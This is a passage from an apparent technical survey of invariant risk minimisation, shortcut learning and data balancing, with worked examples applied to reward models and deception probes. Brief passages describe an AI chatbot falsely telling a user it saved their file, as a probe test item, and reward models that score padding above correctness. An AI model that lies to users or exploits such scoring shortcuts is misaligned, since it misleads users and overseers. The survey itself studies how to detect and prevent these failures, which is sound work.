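In the earlier regression problem, for example, where X1 causes Y and Y causes X2, the invariant predictor uses X1 alone and has a total training loss of 30. Giving X2 a weight of only 0.01 lowers the loss to 29.4, and the IRMv1 penalty barely changes if the weight on X1 adjusts slightly. For a small weight b on X2, the penalty is then about 0.8·λ·b⁴, which is less than λ/100,000,000 when b = 0.01.

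The best solution at any finite λ therefore gives X2 some weight. Plain training gives X2 a weight of 0.94. The penalty reduces this to about 0.23 when λ is 1,000 and about 0.026 when λ is 1,000,000, so making the penalty a thousand times stronger removes only about nine tenths of the remaining weight. Having finite samples limits how much developers can raise λ, because a very large λ leads to the zero predictor.

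A large λ can also trap a weight near zero when the data are perfect. Suppose a single feature has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with the label in every environment, so it is stable and its right weight is 0.5. For a weight β, the IRMv1 penalty is λ(β² − 0.5β)², which is zero at both 0 and 0.5 but positive in between. With half the squared error as the loss and λ at 100, the objective has a second minimum at a weight of about 0.01. Gradient descent that starts anywhere between 0 and 0.24 converges there.

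Huh and Baidya (2022) observed both problems in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*. In a regression task with one invariant and one spurious feature, the result of IRMv1 depended heavily on the starting weights, and most runs did not reach the invariant predictor. In image tasks, IRMv1 often drove the network to output zero for every input, even when they applied the penalty only later in training.

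Chen and colleagues address the conflict in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) by treating the loss and the penalty as separate objectives. They look for Pareto-optimal solutions, where neither objective can improve without the other getting worse. This avoids fixing λ in advance, but someone still has to choose among the solutions. The predictor from plain training is one of them, since no other predictor has a lower training loss.

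### Changing the constraint

Huh and Baidya trace the failure of IRMv1 to the way its constraint links the environments. Ideal IRM requires the average label, given the output, to equal a fixed function of that output. Because the function is the same everywhere, the environments must agree. For squared error, the linear version requires only that

E_e[output × label] = E_e[output²]

in each environment e. The right-hand side can change from one environment to the next, so the constraint keeps nothing constant.

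Their alternative, MRI (for "mirror reflected IRM"), compares the environments directly. Its ideal form requires the average output for each label to be the same in every environment. The practical version, MRI-v1, requires E_e[output × label] to be the same in every environment. In the two-bit example, this quantity is w1·a + w2·b. Since b differs between environments, w2 must be zero, and minimising the loss then gives the ideal predictor, 0.8·X1. More generally, Huh and Baidya prove that a linear MRI-v1 predictor drops all spurious features if there are more environments than spurious features and the environments vary in independent ways.

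The comparison uses a version of Colored MNIST with only 10% label noise. Colour matches the label in 100% of cases in one training environment, 80% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. The table also includes the augmented Lagrangian method, which doesn't need a huge λ because it adds a term that grows as long as a constraint is violated. The reference model is trained in the ordinary way on data where colour is unrelated to the label.

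| Method | Test accuracy (%) | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 80 | 0.73 |
| IRMv1, usual penalty | 52 | 0.69 |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 91 | 0.47 |
| MRI-v1, usual penalty | 86 | 0.40 |
| MRI-v1, augmented Lagrangian | 90 | 0.29 |
| Reference model | 94 | 0.24 |

A model that always outputs zero has a loss of 0.69. With the better optimiser, IRMv1 matches MRI-v1 in accuracy but has a much higher loss. As in the two-bit example, some dependence on colour does not show up in the accuracy. This dependence matters more for a reward model than for a classifier, because training a policy uses the size of the score as well as its sign.

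MRI requires the labels and the invariant features to have the same distribution in every environment, which is a stricter precondition than IRM's. The regression problem violates it because Y varies more in one environment than in the other. For a predictor a·X1 + b·X2, the MRI-v1 quantity is σ²(a + 2b), which is the same at both values of σ² only if a = −2b. Among the predictors that satisfy this equation, the one with the lowest loss always outputs zero, so MRI-v1 discards the causal variable that IRM keeps.

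For a reward model, the output is the score difference between two responses, and the label is which one was preferred. MRI-v1 would then require the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses to be the same in every dataset. A score based only on correctness would violate this if one dataset contained more pairs in which both answers were correct.

Huh and Baidya also tried MRI on VLCS and Terra Incognita, two of the DomainBed datasets. Neither MRI nor IRM improved significantly on plain training. Huh and Baidya attribute this to a lack of overlap between the environments. Another possible explanation is that these datasets lack a harmful shortcut.

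### Changing how networks are trained and tested

Zhang and colleagues kept the IRM objectives but trained in batches of 1,024 images, because the randomness of small batches can help training escape poor local minima. Most earlier experiments on Colored MNIST had computed each update from all 50,000 training images. The smaller batches raised average accuracy over seven IRM methods from 67.0% to 68.4%, which closed about a fifth of the gap to the 73.4% reached by plain training on grayscale images.

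They also tested each model in 19 environments, with the colour error rate running from 5% to 95%, instead of only at the usual 90%. IRM-Game, which trains a separate classifier for each environment and combines their predictions, beat IRMv1 at 90% but did worse across all 19. It averaged 65.7%, compared with 67.1% for IRMv1, and its best and worst results were 8.8 points apart, compared with 3.4 for IRMv1. A single reversed test environment can favour a model that has merely learned to use colour less strongly in one direction.

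The paper's own method, BLOC-IRM, fits a classifier for each environment, averages the classifiers into one, and trains the features so that the average is close to optimal in every environment. The comparison below gives average accuracy in per cent. The first two datasets have planted shortcuts.

| Dataset | Plain training | IRMv1 | BLOC-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects on coloured backgrounds | 41.1 | 64.4 | 66.0 |
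| CIFAR images paired with MNIST digits | 40.4 | 61.5 | 63.7 |
| Celebrity faces | 72.4 | 72.5 | 73.4 |
| VLCS | 63.2 | 62.7 | 63.6 |
| PACS | 70.0 | 68.9 | 70.3 |

BLOC-IRM beats IRMv1 on all five datasets, so part of IRM's poor record is probably due to how people optimised it. But on the last three, BLOC-IRM improves on plain training by one point or less.

### Removing a feature or only shrinking it

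Some penalties can remove a spurious feature completely at a finite strength, while others leave some weight on it however strong they are. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026) explains the difference with mathematics from Landau's theory of phase transitions, which describes, for example, how a magnet loses its magnetisation at a critical temperature.

In their simplest model, a network multiplies a feature X by a weight w in one layer and a weight θ in the next, so the feature's effective weight is w·θ. Ordinary weight decay of strength μ holds down both weights. The task signal a is the average of X times the label, and the environmental sensitivity γ measures how strongly the invariance penalty reacts to the feature. They compare two penalties of strength λ:

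removing: (λγ/2)·w²  shrinking: (λγ/2)·(wθ)².

When both weights are small, the benefit of using the feature is about a·w·θ, which has two small factors. The removing penalty also has two, so it can outweigh the benefit however small the weights are. The shrinking penalty has four, so it becomes negligible relative to the benefit as the weights shrink. Under the shrinking penalty, a feature that is worth using without the penalty therefore remains worth using at some small weight.

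If m is the average of X², the effective weights at the end of training are

removing: (|a| − √(μ(μ + λγ)))/m, or zero if this is negative;

shrinking: (|a| − μ)/(m + λγ), for |a| above μ.

The first expression reaches zero when λ equals

(a²/μ − μ)/γ.

Let μ be 0.1 and m be 1. A shortcut with a = 0.6 and γ = 2 disappears at a strength of (3.6 − 0.1)/2 = 1.75. A stable feature with a = 0.5 and γ = 0.2 survives until (2.5 − 0.1)/0.2 = 12. Between 1.75 and 12 lies a window in which the shortcut is gone and the stable feature remains:

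| Strength λ | Shortcut, removing | Stable feature, removing | Shortcut, shrinking | Stable feature, shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 1.75 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The penalty also shrinks the stable feature's weight, so the ranking of responses depends on the ratio of the two weights. In this example, the ratio of the shortcut's weight to the stable feature's starts at 1.25 and falls towards 1/8 as λ grows, but never goes below it.

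The window can also disappear. If the stable feature has γ = 1.5 instead of 0.2, it vanishes at a penalty strength of 2.4/1.5 = 1.6, before the shortcut does, so no strength removes the shortcut while keeping the stable feature.

A stable feature can have a high sensitivity, γ, because γ depends on what the penalty measures. A penalty that matches average features across environments reacts to any feature that is more common in one of them. For example, correct answers may be common in one preference dataset and rare in another, even if annotators prefer them equally in both. Marginal matching does not exclude colour in Colored MNIST. There, γ for colour would be about zero, so the threshold would be too high to reach and the shortcut would remain.

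Wang, He and Cui classify existing methods by expanding each penalty around small weights. Matching the feature means, with or without the covariances, is a removing penalty. Matching only the covariances is a shrinking penalty, as are IRMv1, Fishr and, under an assumption about equal baseline losses, V-REx. So some of the penalties that can remove a feature completely enforce marginal matching, which is the wrong condition when label rates differ. The leading term of IRMv1's penalty depends on how strongly a feature predicts the label in each environment, not on whether that strength differs between environments. Near zero, IRMv1 therefore pushes both stable and spurious features down, which is how the stable feature in the earlier calculation became trapped at 0.01.

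### How far the simplified model applies

The formulas for the final weights are exact only for this two-layer linear model with squared error. For other smooth losses and networks, they are approximations that hold near the threshold. They describe the point where training settles, but not whether a network reaches it or finds the right features. The threshold also depends on weight decay, and reducing μ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the shortcut's threshold from 1.75 to about 18.

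The most practical limitation is that developers don't know γ. In the experiments that kept the stable feature most reliably, Wang, He and Cui supplied the true sensitivities, and they note that a few training environments can't determine these without further assumptions. Estimates from data are also noisy. A perfectly stable feature had an apparent sensitivity of 0.029 with 256 examples per environment, compared with 0.0005 with 8,192. At a λ of 100, a sensitivity of 0.029 produces a pull 14 times as strong as weight decay, and the stable feature lost weight earlier.

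Some features may also be stable only in combination. In one experiment, two inputs contained opposite background shifts that cancelled when the inputs were added, so only their sum was stable. Penalising each input separately destroyed this sum along with the shortcut. A penalty that accounted for how the inputs varied together preserved the sum, but it again used the true sensitivities. A probe could have the same problem if a model represents deception as a combination of directions that each change with the writing style.

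Wang, He and Cui also tested the predictions on MNIST digits with a bright marker in one corner as the shortcut. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a negative one. Label noise limited a perfect shape rule to 0.75, and plain training scored about 0.22 once the marker's meaning reversed. Several penalties worked well when all four training environments contained the same digit images and differed only in the marker. Matching feature means reached 0.73, and so did V-REx, although it is a shrinking penalty. Both reduced the marker's effect to 1% or less of its effect under plain training. A residual weight can therefore be very small in practice if the penalty can be made strong enough without harming anything else.

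When each environment instead had its own digit images, closely matched but not identical, V-REx scored only 0.55 and left 9% of the marker's effect. Fishr could reduce the effect to about 1%, but only by losing some of its ability to recognise digits, and it scored about 0.54. These environments were a quarter of the size, so the smaller samples may explain some of the poorer results. Separately collected preference datasets, which have different prompts and responses, are more like this version, and they are rarely matched as closely.

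## Telling presentation apart from substance

Even a penalty that worked perfectly would need the right target. The fifth premise is that developers can separate presentation from substance, so that the right label depends only on substance. In text, however, the same words often convey both.

### Necessary and sufficient features

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) gives two definitions that help sort the cases. Both concern whether the label would change if one feature changed and the rest of the text stayed the same.

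- The probability of necessity is the chance that an item would lose its label if someone replaced the feature.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that an item without the feature or the label would gain the label if someone added the feature.

A director's name in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, since replacing "Spielberg" leaves a positive review positive. Now suppose a model must decide whether "The differential will not grow" contradicts a sentence about the differential compounding to a hefty sum. The word "not" is necessary here, because removing it removes the contradiction. But it is far from sufficient, since many sentences contain "not" without contradicting anything. The model goes wrong only if it predicts a contradiction from that word alone.

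*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) contrasts the causal view of spurious correlations with a stricter one, which counts any correlation between a single input feature and the label as spurious. Under the stricter view, the word "not" and the director's name are both spuriously correlated with the label. Joshi and colleagues object that a label depends on its necessary features, so neither independence nor counterfactual invariance is the right goal for those features.

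Their experiments on the sentence-pair dataset MNLI show how irrelevant and necessary features differ in practice. The irrelevant feature was a "!!" added to some sentences. The necessary feature was word overlap between the two sentences, since replacing a shared word with anything but a synonym usually changes the label. For each feature, they balanced the labels, trained models on examples with one value of the feature and tested them on examples with the other. Accuracy hardly changed when the punctuation differed between training and testing. But models trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs, even though overlap had not predicted the label in training.

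They also erased each feature from the network's activations by repeatedly removing the directions a linear classifier could use to predict it. Erasing punctuation barely affected task accuracy, but erasing overlap reduced it sharply. Removing "style" from activations before training a probe risks a similar loss of accuracy.

### Five hard cases

Whether an answer's length is necessary depends on what one cuts, even though length looks clearly irrelevant. Suppose a user asks how to replace a light switch, and the answer begins by telling them to turn off the power and ends with a paragraph that repeats the steps. Deleting the closing paragraph only makes the answer shorter, while deleting the opening sentence also makes it dangerous. Similarly, the effect of changing a shared word depends on whether the replacement is a synonym.

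Hedging changes what a sentence claims. Readers might take "This mushroom is edible" to mean a probability of 95%, and "This mushroom is probably edible" to mean 60%. We can score each version by the average squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), where lower is better. If such claims are true 60% of the time, the hedged version gets 0.24 and the unhedged one 0.36. If they are true 95% of the time, the hedged version gets 0.17 and the unhedged one 0.05. A score that ignored the hedge would rate the two versions equally in both cases.

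Whether tone counts as presentation or substance depends on what the score is for. A user might write that their mother died last week and ask how to close her bank account. Two replies list the same documents, but one opens with a brief condolence and the other with "Great question!" They should get the same score for factual accuracy but different scores for how well they serve this user.

Formatting can affect whether code works. Python uses indentation to mark which lines belong to a loop. In a function that adds up a list, a return statement indented four spaces too far ends the loop after the first number, so the function returns 2 instead of 9 for the list 2, 3, 4. In C, which marks blocks with braces, the same four spaces would only affect the layout.

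Role-play is especially difficult for deception probes. A lie is commonly defined as a statement that the speaker believes is false but intends others to believe. "I have never seen this knife before" is a lie when a guilty suspect tells it to the police, but not when an actor says it on stage. It is also not a lie when a chatbot says it while playing a murder suspect at a user's request, so a deception probe has to take the fictional framing into account. A monitor for weapons advice should usually ignore that framing, because a working recipe for a nerve agent is just as dangerous in a fictional chemist's dialogue.

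These cases suggest three kinds of presentation feature. Some, such as a stray "!!" after a sentence, never matter. Others, such as length, hedges and indentation, matter because changing them can change what the text claims or does. A third kind, which includes tone and role-play, matters only for some purposes. The table shows whether each edit should be able to change each of three scores.

| Edit | Is the statement or code correct? | Does it help this user? | Is the speaker lying? |
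|---|---|---|---|
| Add "!!" at the end | no | no | no |
| Repeat the answer in a closing paragraph | no | slightly | no |
| Delete a needed safety step | yes | yes | no, unless it is meant to mislead |
| Turn a flat claim into a hedged one | yes | yes | yes |
| Add a condolence for a grieving user | no | yes | no |
| Move a Python return statement into the loop | yes | yes | no |
| Put a false sentence into a requested role-play | no | yes | yes |

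Developers have to decide what the score is for, because collecting more data won't let them settle the third column while ignoring the second. Ordinary preference labels make this harder, since an annotator who picks the better response may be judging correctness, helpfulness and manner at once.

### Ignoring too much

Training a score to ignore presentation can also make it ignore substance. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) calls this excessive invariance. The paper defines a change to an input as semantic if it would change an ideal judge's label, and as a nuisance if it would not. A classifier can err by reacting to nuisance changes or by ignoring semantic ones.

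The researchers demonstrated the second failure with an image network that can run backwards. Its final layer holds 1,000 values that determine the class probabilities and many others that the classifier never uses. They combined the 1,000 values from one image with the unused values from another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image but got exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 classes. A similar attack worked on an ordinary network, ResNet-152.

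Jacobsen and colleagues put much of the blame on the usual cross-entropy loss. Once a few features predict the training labels well, the loss does little to make the network use any others. Their remedy is to train a second classifier to predict the label from the unused values, while training the main network to make that classifier fail. The aim is to leave no information about the label in the features the main classifier doesn't use. This reverses DANN, which removes information about the environment from the features the classifier does use.

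Training for invariance can make the problem worse. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) give the example of a handwritten 3. Changing only 20 pixels turns it into a 5 for human readers, but an excessively invariant model still classifies it as a 3.

The researchers made 100 images by changing a limited number of pixels, and people saw a different digit in 55 of them. An ordinary network agreed with people on 80% of those 55, while networks designed to resist small perturbations agreed on only 27% to 58%. One defence had a mathematical proof that, for 87% of test images, changing every pixel by up to 0.4 (on a scale from 0 to 1) could not alter the correct prediction. An author then edited 50 images by hand within that limit, and the model agreed with the human labels on 12% of them. The proof was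 sound, but some of the changes it covered turn one digit into another, so the prediction should have changed.

To avoid this by choosing a better limit on what counts as a small change, a developer would need a distance measure that always places inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had it could give each new input the label of its nearest labelled example. Counting changed words doesn't work for text, because "You can take this with alcohol" and "You cannot take this with alcohol" differ by one word, while a paraphrase may change every word and keep the advice.

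This doesn't rule out narrower edits whose effect is known in advance. Small rotations and shifts don't change which digit an image shows, and models that also trained on these agreed with people more often, but those trained to resist large pixel changes still did worse than an ordinary network.

### When the misleading cue is usually right

A shortcut may also be useful evidence most of the time. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this in models that answer questions about images. They collected 124 kinds of misleading cue, each with one question about a real image and ten about synthetic images. For example, an umbrella on a sunny day can lead a model to answer that it is raining. The researchers trained two models on some kinds of cue and tested them on others.

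| Training data | Qwen, misleading cue | Qwen, ordinary | Llama, misleading cue | Llama, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 35.2 | 81.2 | 41.6 | 73.4 |
| Real questions with misleading cues | 45.6 | 81.4 | 59.2 | 66.5 |
| Synthetic questions with misleading cues | 78.4 | 67.2 | 80.0 | 56.8 |
| Those synthetic questions plus ordinary ones | 64.8 | 74.5 | 71.2 | 64.7 |

Training on synthetic misleading cases more than doubled Qwen's accuracy on kinds of cue it had not seen in training, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 percentage points. Llama's accuracy on ordinary questions fell by almost 17 points. Adding ordinary questions to the training data recovered about half of each loss but somewhat reduced the gain on the unseen kinds of cue.

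Yang and colleagues suggest that the models depend on shortcuts for much of their ordinary performance. This is plausible, since people carrying umbrellas usually are in the rain. But the ordinary questions used images from existing benchmarks, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from training on synthetic images. The models may also have learned to avoid answers that look obvious. Ordinary accuracy still fell when the researchers raised the share of misleading cases while keeping the amount of training data fixed, so the amount of training can't be the whole explanation. A reward model trained mostly on pairs where the shorter answer wins could similarly learn to score short answers higher, even ones that omit a needed step.

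### Invariance within groups

If a feature matters in some settings and not in others, requiring invariance across all of them throws away too much. Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance*, propose applying IRM only within groups of similar environments. They illustrate it with

y = x1 + c·x2 + noise,

where c is +1 in some environments and −1 in others. IRM across all environments has to discard x2, because the sign of its effect changes. If x1, x2 and the noise are independent and each have variance σ², the squared error is then 2σ². Within a group where c stays the same, IRM can keep x2 and halve the error. It can still reject a third variable that is an effect of y.

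They tested this on house prices, grouping homes by period of construction. They trained on homes built between 1910 and 1970 and predicted the prices of newer ones.

| Method | Training homes built | Average error | Error in the worst decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 1910–1970 | 0.475 | 1.037 |
| IRM | 1910–1970 | 0.522 | 1.129 |
| Plain training | 1930–1970 | 0.431 | 0.963 |
| IRM within the group | 1930–1970 | 0.427 | 0.873 |

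IRM within the group did much better than IRM on all the homes, but its average error was almost the same as with plain training on the same group. The IRM penalty made a clearer difference in the worst decade.

For a reward model, the groups could be types of task, such as mathematics and poetry. Within each type, a developer could penalise changes in the effect of length across source models, while allowing that effect to differ between types. But each group would have fewer examples and fewer environments, and IRM already needs more environments than most developers have.

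Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, published in November, split the rule for the label instead of the environments. They write the probability of a label as

P_e(Y = y | X = x) = ρ_y(x, ψ_e(x)).

The function ρ is the same in every environment, so a developer can estimate it from labelled training data. The function ψ changes with the environment but does not involve the label, so the developer can estimate it from unlabelled inputs in the new environment.

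An example with phishing emails shows how this works. Suppose that, among emails from unknown senders, phishing emails contain five links on average and ordinary ones contain one, at every company. The share of these emails that are phishing varies between companies. If unlabelled emails from unknown senders at a new company average m links, the share of phishing among them must be

(m − 1)/(5 − 1).

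An average of two links gives 25%, and an average of four gives 75%. The right guess about an unknown sender therefore differs between the two companies, and we can work this out without labeling any new emails.

In simulations with two labels, this method was about 95% accurate, compared with roughly 50% or less for the alternatives. It also did best at predicting the brightness of a light in data from a tabletop optical system. But the simulations included what the method needs, an effect of the label that works the same way everywhere. With more than two labels, the main version needs several such effects. Preference labels come after the text, so the text can't be one of their effects. A developer would need a recorded effect of the preference, perhaps whether the user asked the same question again, and would have to show that it meant the same thing in every setting. Goddard and Xiang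 did not test the method on language.

### Telling the model which environment it is in

A simpler approach is to give the model a description of the environment as part of its input. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, study cases where the best label for the same input differs between environments. They prove that the best predictor with access to the description beats the best one without it by at least

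γ·ε/2.

Here γ is the smallest gap in probability between the best label and the runner-up, and ε is the chance that two randomly drawn descriptions have different best labels for the same input. Suppose two equally common groups of annotators prefer opposite responses in 80% of pairs, and each annotator follows their group's preference 80% of the time. Then γ is 0.6 and ε is 0.4, which guarantees a gain of 12 percentage points. The actual gain is 24 points, because a model without the group information is right only half the time on the disputed pairs.

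The gains varied widely between experiments. In a sentiment task where annotators often disagreed, plain training reached 49.1%, IRM 48.1%, and a model that also received each annotator's demographic profile 90.5%. That gain is surprisingly large for details such as age and region, possibly because the profiles nearly identify individual annotators, which would help if some of the same people labelled both the training and test data. On Amazon reviews, adding other reviews by the same person raised accuracy only from 72.2% to 73.4%. On PACS, where the correct label doesn't depend on the picture's style, the description made no difference with a large CLIP model.

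Long, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Classifier for Domain Generalization*, make a more general case for keeping information that is specific to an environment. If the features and labels together have the same distribution in every environment, the label must be equally predictable everywhere. It can then be no more predictable than it was in the hardest environment. They prove that the total training loss rises by at least

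Σ_i [I(X_i; Y) − min_j I(X_j; Y)],

where I(X_i; Y) is the information that the input in environment i carries about the label. Take the earlier example in which expert annotators choose the correct response in 90% of pairs and hurried ones in 65%. If correctness is the only thing that predicts their choices, and each label is equally common, it carries 0.53 bits about the experts' choices and 0.07 about the hurried workers'. Forcing the two to match costs at least 0.46 bits per pair on the expert data.

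Long and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the extra loss in the test environment, but the bound compares the best possible predictors for that environment, which a developer can't fit without test labels. In Colored MNIST, for example, colour points to the wrong label 90% of the time in the test environment. A predictor fitted there would use colour to improve its predictions, but one fitted on the training data would learn the opposite relationship between colour and label.

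For preference data, giving the reward model a description of the annotator or the instructions seems more promising than applying a penalty across annotators, which would penalize the model for using correctness. After training, the developer could set the description to "expert" for every response. If experts also prefer longer responses, the reward model would still favor them.

### A two-sided test

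Testing for both kinds of failure requires two checks. An item's score should stay nearly the same when only its presentation changes, and should move in the right direction when its substance changes. The rewritten refusals in the background section test presentation, and the change from "bomb" to "bread" tests substance.

Let f(z, s) be the score of a response with substance z and presentation s. For a tolerance τ and a required margin m, the two conditions are

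|f(z, s) − f(z, s′)| ≤ τ for any two presentations s and s′,

f(z_good, s) − f(z_bad, s) ≥ m for any presentation s.

If m is larger than τ, the good response wins even when the two responses differ in presentation:

f(z_good, s′) ≥ f(z_good, s) − τ ≥ f(z_bad, s) + m − τ > f(z_bad, s).

Testing presentation alone is not enough, because a constant score passes. If f is always 0, no rewrite changes it, so the presentation condition holds even with τ = 0. But correct and wrong answers then get the same score, so the substance condition fails for every positive m. An invariance penalty on its own has the same weakness, and some of the IRMv1 networks described earlier ended up giving zero for every input.

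A small response to padding can also make a reward model look more robust than it is. Suppose that correcting an answer raises reward model A's score by 2 and adding a paragraph of padding raises it by 0.5. For reward model B, the figures are 0.2 and 0.1. B responds less to padding, but padding has half as much effect as correctness in B and only a quarter as much in A. Three paragraphs of padding would make a wrong answer beat a correct one under B, but not under A. Developers should therefore compare the effect of presentation with the effect of substance instead of reporting the effect of presentation alone.

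Each of the three kinds of feature needs its own kind of test item. A developer can add or remove a stray "!!". For length, a fair presentation edit adds or removes repetition, and a fair substance edit replaces a needed step with padding of the same length. For role-play, a developer testing a deception probe could keep the story the same and vary whether the chatbot steps out of it to tell the user something false, such as that it has saved their file.

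Even a careful substance edit may test more than its author intended. Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large, a language model trained on MNLI, on two sets of sentence pairs with high word overlap where the first sentence did not imply the second. The model got 93.6% right on pairs from MNLI and 56.2% on HANS, a set designed to expose reliance on overlap. HANS also has constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", so unfamiliar grammar may explain some of the errors. A low score on one set of substance edits is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut unless other kinds of edits give the same result.

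## Changing the data: balanced sets and rewritten pairs

The methods described so far mostly change the objective and leave the training data alone. A developer can also change the data so that a shortcut no longer predicts the label, then train as usual. In 2021 and 2022, simple versions of this approach came close to the best specialised methods on image and text benchmarks.

Augmentation, the oldest version, adds altered copies of the training examples and keeps their labels. In DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used it even for plain training, randomly cropping, flipping and recolouring all images except the MNIST digits. If the alteration makes a feature random, the feature stops predicting the label. On Colored MNIST, giving every digit a random colour makes colour match the label half the time. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) lists 73.1% accuracy in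 the reversed environment for a method that trains on recoloured digits, the same as for training on grayscale images.

Partial augmentation only weakens the shortcut. With labels coded as +1 and −1, the best linear rule for the pooled training data has weights of 0.29 on shape and 0.60 on colour. Randomly recolouring half the images changes the weights to 0.45 and 0.27. The weight on colour reaches zero only when all the images are randomly recoloured.

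Vuong and colleagues prove a general version. A predictor generalises to all environments if the training data cover every value of the causal features and the predictor is optimal on both the training data and every altered copy that leaves those features unchanged. Nobody can list all such alterations for text. Some are easy to program, such as removing bold type, but no simple rule can rewrite a condescending answer in a neutral tone.

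### Balancing the groups

Another option is to balance the groups, where a group is a combination of label and shortcut. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested two ways to do this. Subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest, and reweighting draws examples from small groups more often. They tried 50 random hyperparameter settings for each method and ran each setting five times. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

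| Method | Celebrity faces | Waterbirds | MNLI sentence pairs | Toxic comments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Group reweighting | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Group subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Subsampling took about five minutes per pass through the data, compared with 39 for Group DRO. Most of Group DRO's lead comes from MNLI, where the shortcut is a negation word such as "never", which often accompanies a contradiction but occurs in only 7% of the training pairs. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for such a mild shortcut because it discards so much data. Subsampling keeps about 4% of the pairs on MNLI, but it keeps only about 5% of the images on Waterbirds and scored best there, so the amount of discarded data can't be the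 whole explanation. Judging how two sentences relate may take more examples than recognising a bird.

Reweighting, like Group DRO, has little effect once a large network fits every training example. Subsampling largely avoids this problem. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularisation, reweighting lost 12 points on average and subsampling lost 1.5. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that when extreme values are common, discarding data to balance the groups can lower the worst-group error of maximum-margin classifiers, which depend on the examples nearest the boundary.

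All these figures rely on group labels in the validation data. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average accuracy instead, plain training lost 15.6 points, Group DRO 14.9 and subsampling 10.4. They conclude that group labels matter more for model selection than for training.

Balancing preference data can also introduce a bias. Suppose the longer response wins 60% of pairs. A developer can balance the set by randomly discarding a third of the pairs that the longer response won. This multiplies the longer response's odds of winning by 2/3, whatever the two responses say. If annotators simply favour length, balancing roughly cancels their bias. But suppose they ignore length, and longer responses win because they are more often correct. Two equally correct responses were then equally likely to win before balancing, but afterwards the longer one wins only 40% of the time, so the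 reward model learns to penalise length. The bird photographs don't have this problem because the researchers pasted the birds onto the backgrounds themselves.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that balanced data may be needed only for the final step of training. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds that varied in the share of birds with a matching background, then tested each network on ordinary pictures and on pictures with a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

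| Training birds on a matching background | Ordinary test pictures | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

Even the network trained without any images of waterbirds on land could classify the birds almost perfectly when the background was removed. It had learned the right features, but its last layer put too much weight on the background.

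Their method, deep feature reweighting, therefore trains a network in the ordinary way, discards the last layer and fits a new one on a small group-balanced set. The new layer is a logistic regression on the network's features, with a penalty that encourages it to drop irrelevant ones. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on the celebrity faces and from 65.9% to 74.7% on MNLI. Group DRO scored 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7%, but it needed group labels for the whole training set.

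Retraining the last layer can't recover features that the network hasn't learned. Kirichenko and colleagues made images with an easy digit on top and a harder picture below, and trained networks on data where the digit always predicted the label. They could still identify the lower picture from the networks' features when it was another digit or an item of clothing, but not reliably when it was a car or a truck. Retraining also only partly corrected an image classifier that relied on texture, raising the share of its decisions based on shape from 21% to 34%. A network trained from scratch on images without the usual textures reached 81%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that, on medical data, the method can help the worst-performing group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

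These experiments used ResNet-50 and BERT, which are small by today's standards. If their main finding also holds for large language models, much of the work on invariant features addresses the wrong part of the network. A linear probe is already a last layer on frozen features, so the useful question is which data to fit it on. A developer could refit the last layer of a reward model on a few thousand well-chosen pairs.

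Classifiers built on good features still need such data. In *From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data*, Bai, Ji and colleagues (2025) fitted linear classifiers on frozen features from CLIP, a large network pretrained on images and captions. On the reversed environment of Colored MNIST, plain training scored 9.3% and IRM 11.8%.

### Two kinds of matched pair

Balancing requires someone to record the shortcut and to find examples of every group. Matched pairs can avoid both requirements.

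One kind of pair differs only in substance. Kaushik and colleagues (2020) asked human editors to revise labelled documents so that a different label applied, changing only what was necessary. *Explaining the efficacy of counterfactually augmented data* reports that many spurious correlations in the original data were absent from the edited data. If an editor turns a positive review of a Spielberg film into a negative one, the director's name appears once with each label. The edits therefore balance every feature the editors leave unchanged, including shortcuts nobody has thought of.

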